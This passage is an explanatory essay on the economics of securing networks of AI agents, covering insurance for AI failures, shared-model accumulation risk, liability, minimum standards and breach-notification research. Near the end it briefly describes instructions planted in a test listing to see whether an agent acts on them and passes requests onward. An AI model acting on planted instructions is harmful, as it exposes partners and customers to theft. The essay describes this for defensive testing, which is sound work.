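A few companies sell policies written for AI. Munich Re's aiSure pays when a system performs worse than the insurer and customer agreed. Armilla AI covers up to $25 million per customer for failures such as inaccurate output. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also maintains the AIUC-1 standard, offers up to $50 million and requires certification first. These policies come closest to the kind that could improve Booker's security, since the insurer inspects the system. Some are narrow. According to CSIS, an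 addition to the insurer AXA XL's cyber policy covers companies running their own generative models but not those using services such as ChatGPT. That exclusion would leave out many small firms.

The market may also fill these gaps without help. CSIS cites the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that fears about whether AI can be insured would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They reasoned that existing policies were already paying some claims and that a dedicated market would develop, as it had for cyber risk.

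### Losses that arrive together

An insurer can predict its total claims if its customers' losses are independent. Suppose it covers 1,000 developers like Booker's, each with an independent 5% chance of losing $10 million in a given year. It expects to pay $500 million a year, and the total would stay below about $710 million in nearly every year. The insurer could charge each developer $500,000 a year and hold about $210 million in reserve.

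Now suppose that all 1,000 agents use the same language model and that every breach comes from a flaw in it, so either all of them fail or none do. The expected payout is still $500 million a year, but the insurer now has a 5% chance each year of having to pay $10 billion. It needs $9.5 billion in reserve. If investors want a 10% yearly return on that money, each developer must pay another $950,000, compared with $21,000 when losses are independent. Insurers call the danger of many claims from one cause accumulation risk.

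Real agents are somewhere between these extremes. Trout and colleagues report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, provide the models for more than 80% of business deployments. Many developers keep a second provider ready, which helps during an outage but helps less against planted instructions that work on several models, or theft that nobody notices for days. Even an unlikely shared failure can be expensive to insure. An insurer that wanted to survive a $10 billion loss would have to hold about that much, even if the chance of the loss were only 1% a year.

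If an insurer charged developers more for using a model that many of its other customers also used, they would have a reason to consider that choosing a popular model makes that model a slightly better target. But the charge should fall when a developer limits what a compromised model could do, for instance with a payment cap enforced by ordinary software. Otherwise it would push developers towards obscure models with weaker security.

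Insurers now mostly control accumulation risk by setting low coverage limits and excluding failures at the companies that supply the models. These exclusions are hard to apply. After a theft through Booker, someone would have to determine whether the model was defective or the developer had given Booker too much power. Trout and colleagues suggest keeping detailed logs and running the same inputs through the model without Booker's other software. Often both causes will have contributed, and the policy should specify in advance how to handle such cases.

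### Proposals from the industry and CSIS

Trout and colleagues want insurers to build the parts of the market that no single company has much reason to pay for, including a shared database of incidents, consistent policy wording and models of large disasters. Claims records for agents would soon be out of date, so insurers would rely more on simulated attacks to measure how much damage an agent could do and on trials under normal conditions to measure how often it failed. Premiums would also depend on how much a customer used its agents.

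If Booker's premium rose with the number of bookings, its developer would have a reason to consider how widely to deploy the agent as well as how well to protect it. A security budget alone covers only protection. The insurer might get the booking figures from the company that provides the model, but the developer would then have to accept that its supplier was sharing information about the developer's business.

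CSIS makes four proposals. The US government should create a database of AI incidents, with reporting voluntary for most incidents and compulsory for severe ones. State insurance regulators should agree on how broad exclusions may be and require insurers to say whether each policy covers AI. Governments should license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Congress should prepare a federal guarantee for catastrophic losses but activate it later.

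Both documents come from people with a stake in the outcome. The title page of Trout and colleagues' report lists four employees of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though the number given in its disclosure is three. Other co-authors work for insurers such as QBE and Generali, for the broker Aon, and for Anthropic and OpenAI. The company's estimate that poor insurance could cost the American economy $200 billion over ten years is based on its own adjustments to an International Monetary Fund model. CSIS's paper received funding from Fathom, the non-profit that developed the verification scheme the paper recommends. A Fathom employee also co-wrote Trout's report.

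These interests least affect the case for an incident database, because Schwarcz and Wolff also recommend compulsory data collection despite their low opinion of cyber insurers. Licensed verifiers are more contentious. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, another of Trout's co-authors, has objected that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that a public licence and a ban on owning shares in customers would limit this. Verifiers would still want repeat business under both rules, so an insurer with its own money at risk should still run some tests itself.

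### Mutual insurers and government backstops

A mutual insurer belongs to its customers, who share its losses and so have a reason to inspect one another. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators set up an industry mutual and an organisation to inspect their plants. Operators with good inspection results paid lower premiums. Trout and colleagues credit this arrangement with helping to reduce serious incidents, and they suggest a similar mutual for the companies that develop the most advanced AI models.

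A mutual could also work for connected agents. If the developers of Assistant, Booker and Payer insured one another, a breach at Booker would cost the group $8 million, and the group would want Booker's developer to spend about $347,000 on security. This is much closer to the $400,000 optimum than $216,000 is, and it falls short only because the customers' $2 million loss is still outside the group. But a mutual needs members that don't all fail together. If the three developers used the same model, they would mostly be promising to rescue each other when none could afford to. A mutual of model providers would also have few members, and those competitors would be reluctant to show one another their security.

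When losses are too large for any group of firms to cover, a government may be the only body with enough money. The American system for nuclear accidents, created by the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, has three layers. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry together covers roughly the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. Since operators share the second layer, each has a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. CSIS prefers this system to the federal terrorism insurance programme that followed the attacks of September 2001. Trout and colleagues describe that programme as a straight subsidy and link it to moral hazard.

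A free government guarantee would weaken the premium's effect on security. If a government covered losses above $1 billion in a shared failure that cost $10 billion, insurers would charge for only a tenth of the loss and would have little reason to demand precautions against the rest. Governments could charge for the guarantee or make it conditional on meeting security requirements. Ruling out a guarantee in advance doesn't fully avoid the problem, because large companies may expect a rescue anyway.

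Defining which losses qualify would also be difficult. A nuclear accident is easy to identify and locate, but a faulty model could cause small losses at thousands of businesses, many of which might not trace them to the model. Unclear definitions can lead to long and expensive disputes. After the NotPetya cyberattack, Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing their policies' exclusion for acts of war. The dispute over about $1.4 billion lasted until a settlement in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

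## Choosing and combining the remedies, and checking that they work

An assessor should identify why a developer spends too little on security before choosing a remedy, because a remedy helps only if it addresses that cause. Making Booker's developer pay for travellers' losses won't fix a flaw in a free toolkit, and an agreement between developers won't last if each would gain by breaking it.

| Cause of underinvestment | Remedy | What it needs | Sign that it is failing |
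|---|---|---|---|
| External loss | Liability, or a contract to compensate others | Victims who can trace the breach and a developer that can pay | Victims go unpaid, or precautions stay the same |
| Coordination failure | Joint promises, shared audits or a temporary subsidy | Protection that each developer would buy if its partners had it | Developers drop the protection when the subsidy ends |
| Weakest link | A minimum for every developer, backed by refusal to connect | Checks that also cover indirect routes | Breaches arrive through certified or exempt agents |
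| Shared software | Joint funding for maintainers, and safe defaults | A flaw that one repair can remove for everyone | Developers don't install the repair or switch it on |
| Common model | Limits enforced outside the model, and premiums that reflect shared exposure | Knowledge of which agents use which model | One attack works against several developers' agents |

These causes often occur together. Suppose Booker's developer ignores travellers' losses and is also waiting for Payer's developer to act. An agreement between the two could end the waiting, but neither developer's budget would account for travellers' losses.

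### Why liability and minimum requirements work better together

Shavell recommended combining liability with a uniform minimum standard because liability fails for firms that can't pay or won't be sued, while a uniform minimum fails for firms that are unusually risky or unusually safe. He proposed a fairly low minimum for everyone, with liability giving the riskier firms a reason to do more.

For example, suppose Booker's developer has $5 million to lose, and the restaurant agent's developer has at most $400,000 to lose, which is too little for liability to make any precaution worth buying. With liability alone, the total expected cost of the two agents is $1,211,000 a year, because the restaurant agent has no protection. With a $58,000 minimum alone, it is $1,223,000, because Booker's developer does nothing beyond the minimum. With both, it falls to $1,177,000.

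Shavell concluded that meeting a regulatory minimum should not automatically protect a firm from liability, since the firm may be riskier than the ones the regulator had in mind. He also concluded that a court should not always find a firm negligent for missing the minimum, since some firms pose so little risk that the required precaution isn't worth its cost.

Shavell also considered the cost of running each system. Courts act only after harm occurs, but inspectors have to check every developer, including those that would never have a breach. This favours inspecting only a few important controls, such as short-lived tokens and payment caps, and leaving the rest to liability.

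### Where one remedy weakens another

A minimum security requirement can undermine liability if it is set low and meeting it shields a developer from claims. Insurance can likewise undermine a penalty. Meeting a $400,000 minimum leaves Booker's developer $68,000 a year worse off than its own best choice. If inspectors would catch a violation in one year out of four, a fine above $272,000 makes complying the better choice. But if an insurer pays the fine and charges the same premium whether or not the developer complies, the developer does better by ignoring the rule. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority bars the firms it regulates from insuring against its fines.

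The cost of notifying customers can lose its effect in the same way. Anderson's *Economics* chapter observes that breach-disclosure laws have made breaches insurable events. In its example, a retailer that loses 47 million records and pays $5 to write to each customer has a claim of $235 million.

If partners permanently refuse to connect to any agent whose developer admits to a breach, developers will report fewer breaches. A platform could instead suspend the affected permissions until the developer fixes the fault, and reserve permanent removal for developers that hide breaches.

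### The remedies compared for Booker

| Remedy | Security spending | Chance of a breach | Total expected cost | What others need to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $216,000 | 7.9% | $1,007,000 | Nothing |
| Liability, with $5m to lose | $254,000 | 7.1% | $961,000 | Courts: who caused a breach and what it cost |
| A minimum of $400,000 | $400,000 | 5% | $900,000 | Regulators: everyone's possible losses, how much precautions reduce the risk and whether the developer has taken them |
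| Liability with compulsory, well-priced insurance | $400,000 | 5% | $900,000 | Insurers: how much each precaution reduces claims. Regulators: whether the policy covers enough. Courts: cause and cost |

The minimum and the well-priced insurance lead to the same spending, but a mistake in designing the insurance can be much more expensive than a mistake in setting the minimum. If the regulator set the minimum at $300,000, the total expected cost would be $925,000, so the rule would still achieve about three-quarters of the possible saving. If it set the minimum at $550,000, the cost would be $935,000. If the insurer covered everything at a flat premium, the expected cost would rise to $2.5 million.

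The safest package for Booker is therefore probably a moderate minimum, liability for everyone's losses, and compulsory insurance so that victims are paid. Until lawmakers require this, Payer's developer could put similar terms in its contracts and refuse agents that don't meet them.

### What breach-notification laws have achieved

Between 2003 and 2018, every American state began requiring firms that lost personal data to tell the people affected. Lawmakers hoped that victims would protect themselves and that fear of bad publicity would make firms more careful. Because the states adopted this remedy at different times, they provide a useful test of it.

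Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that disclosure laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. They used identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to compare changes in states that had adopted a law with changes over the same period in states that had not. This comparison removes lasting differences between states and nationwide trends.

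That estimate is uncertain. In a working version that put the fall at 5.7%, Romanosky and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%. They found no extra benefit from stricter laws, and some signs that the effect faded within 18 months. According to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, an even earlier version, with data only up to 2007, found a fall of 2%.

The laws also differed in ways that seem to matter. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared each state that adopted a provision with a mix of states that had not, weighted to match the adopting state's earlier rate of identity-theft reports.

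| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Duty to tell a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Duty to tell credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Duty to report stolen encrypted data if the thief could unlock it | −11.5% |
| Right for victims to sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

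The figures can't simply be added, because each comes from a separate comparison. The figure for deadlines is less reliable than most, because the comparison states matched the adopting states poorly before the change. Kesari also warns that victims report only a fraction of identity theft.

Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, were more pessimistic. They found no fall in the number or size of breaches from 2005 to 2019. Identity theft fell in the early years, but they found no significant effect over the whole period. The breach count is a weak test, because notification laws make firms disclose breaches they would previously have hidden. The long-run result for identity theft doesn't have that problem, so it is a stronger reason to doubt that the laws had a lasting effect.

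Another way to test the laws is to measure firms' precautions directly. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, examined the web-server software of 213,810 companies. After California passed its law, firms based there used software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been. Older software was associated with more breaches, but an improvement this small would probably prevent few of them.

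The effect may be modest partly because customers rarely punish a breached firm. Thieves stole 56 million card numbers from the American retailer Home Depot in 2014. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, compared 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, a rival chain, with 114 that were farther from one, and found no evidence that customers had switched. Their sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of more than 10%, but their count of visits makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely.

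These studies suggest that, for agents, telling a regulator and partner developers by a fixed deadline is better than relying on letters to customers. Romanosky and colleagues cite a survey in which 44% of identity-theft victims had ignored letters about a breach. Payer's developer, by contrast, could block Booker's payment requests within minutes of a warning.

### Ranking networks by the spam they send

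Publishing security comparisons can put pressure on firms even when customers don't notice breaches. Much spam comes from hijacked computers, and the organisation running their network, such as an internet provider, can often stop it. Tang, Linden and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure*, measured outgoing spam from 1,718 networks in eight countries. Every month, they named the worst performers in the United States, Canada, Belgium and Turkey, but kept the results for four similar countries private. Networks in the countries with public rankings cut their outgoing spam by about 16% relative to the others.

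The result suggests that providers also reduced infections, but spam measures infections only indirectly, because a provider can block outgoing mail without cleaning the infected computers. The researchers chose which countries would get public rankings and promoted the website there, so other differences between countries may explain part of the fall in spam.

Tang and colleagues found that organisations in a ranking were less likely to improve when the worst performer sent a lot of spam, perhaps because their own record then looked acceptable. A ranking should therefore show developers how their agents compare with similar ones, not only with the worst. Embarrassment also has little effect on firms that profit from abuse. *Information Disclosure and Security Policy Design*, which describes a randomised experiment in Asia, suggests that phishing sites hosted by malicious organisations may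 require stronger regulation.

Tang and colleagues used spam data collected by outsiders, so a network could not improve its rank by staying silent. A payment platform could similarly publish the share of each agent's requests that turned out to be fraudulent.

### What to measure in a network of agents

Incident reports are more useful when they include the losses of partners and customers and show how much people used the agent. Suppose Booker has 20 thefts in a year with 1 million bookings, then 30 in a year with 3 million. The theft rate has halved, but more people have lost money, so an assessor needs both the rate and the total. Trout and colleagues compare incidents with usage across the most advanced AI systems. They also propose an anonymous, voluntary reporting system for AI, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. The AI system could collect near misses as well as losses.

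Outside testers should trace an attack from one agent to the next. They could plant a harmless instruction in a test listing and see whether Booker acts on it, whether Payer receives a request and how much Payer would pay. They would need permission from all three developers because, as Reid and colleagues emphasise, none of the developers controls the whole system. The testers should repeat some tests to see whether the network has improved, and add new ones to check whether developers have merely learned to pass the old ones.

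The sooner access is revoked, the less time a thief has to use a stolen token. In the Drift theft, the intruder began copying data 12 days before Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens. Most of that delay may have passed before anyone noticed the theft, so developers should record detection time and revocation time separately. They can measure revocation time in a drill by revoking a test token without warning and noting when each partner stops accepting it.

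Developers can also estimate the value of faster revocation. If thieves controlling Booker could steal $50,000 an hour, cutting the response time from ten hours to one would save $450,000 per breach. With a 7.9% yearly chance of a breach, that would be worth about $36,000 a year to everyone combined.

An assessor should also compare spending with exposure, meaning the losses that a breach could cause. If Booker became busier and a breach came to cost $20 million, the best budget would rise from $400,000 to about $607,000. A developer that still spent $400,000 would be underinvesting by $207,000, even though it had not cut its budget. The correct ratio varies between agents. For Booker, the best budget is 16% of the expected loss without protection, and for the restaurant agent it is 23%, so the comparison works best between similar agents.

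### Why falling incident counts can mislead

Suppose a network has 100 breaches in one year and developers report 40% of them. The next year there are 80 breaches, but a new law raises reporting to 70%. The official count rises from 40 to 56 even though security has improved. A rule that made developers afraid to report breaches could lower the count, and so look like a success, even as security got worse.

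The *Economics* chapter describes how police found it easier to discourage people from reporting cybercrime than to investigate it, which for years let them claim that crime was falling when it was moving online. An assessor can check for similar underreporting by comparing developers' reports with figures from the victims' side, such as refunds and disputed charges. If Booker's developer reports fewer thefts while Payer refunds more of Booker's payments, the developer may be missing thefts or hiding them.

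Rare disasters cause a different problem, because even ten years without one would be weak evidence that a rule had reduced the risk. If a shared model has a 5% chance of failing each year, there is a 60% chance that it won't fail in a given decade. Tests of the model and its limits would be better evidence.

Attackers may also switch to less protected agents. To test a new requirement, a marketplace could apply it to a random half of its agents first and compare the two halves. Suppose each half had 100 thefts before the test. Afterwards, the protected half has 70 and the other half has 115, because some attackers have switched targets. If the marketplace compared only the two halves, the requirement would appear to have prevented 45 thefts, but the total fell by only 15. The marketplace should therefore track the total as well as the difference, and check whether thefts have risen on other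 platforms.
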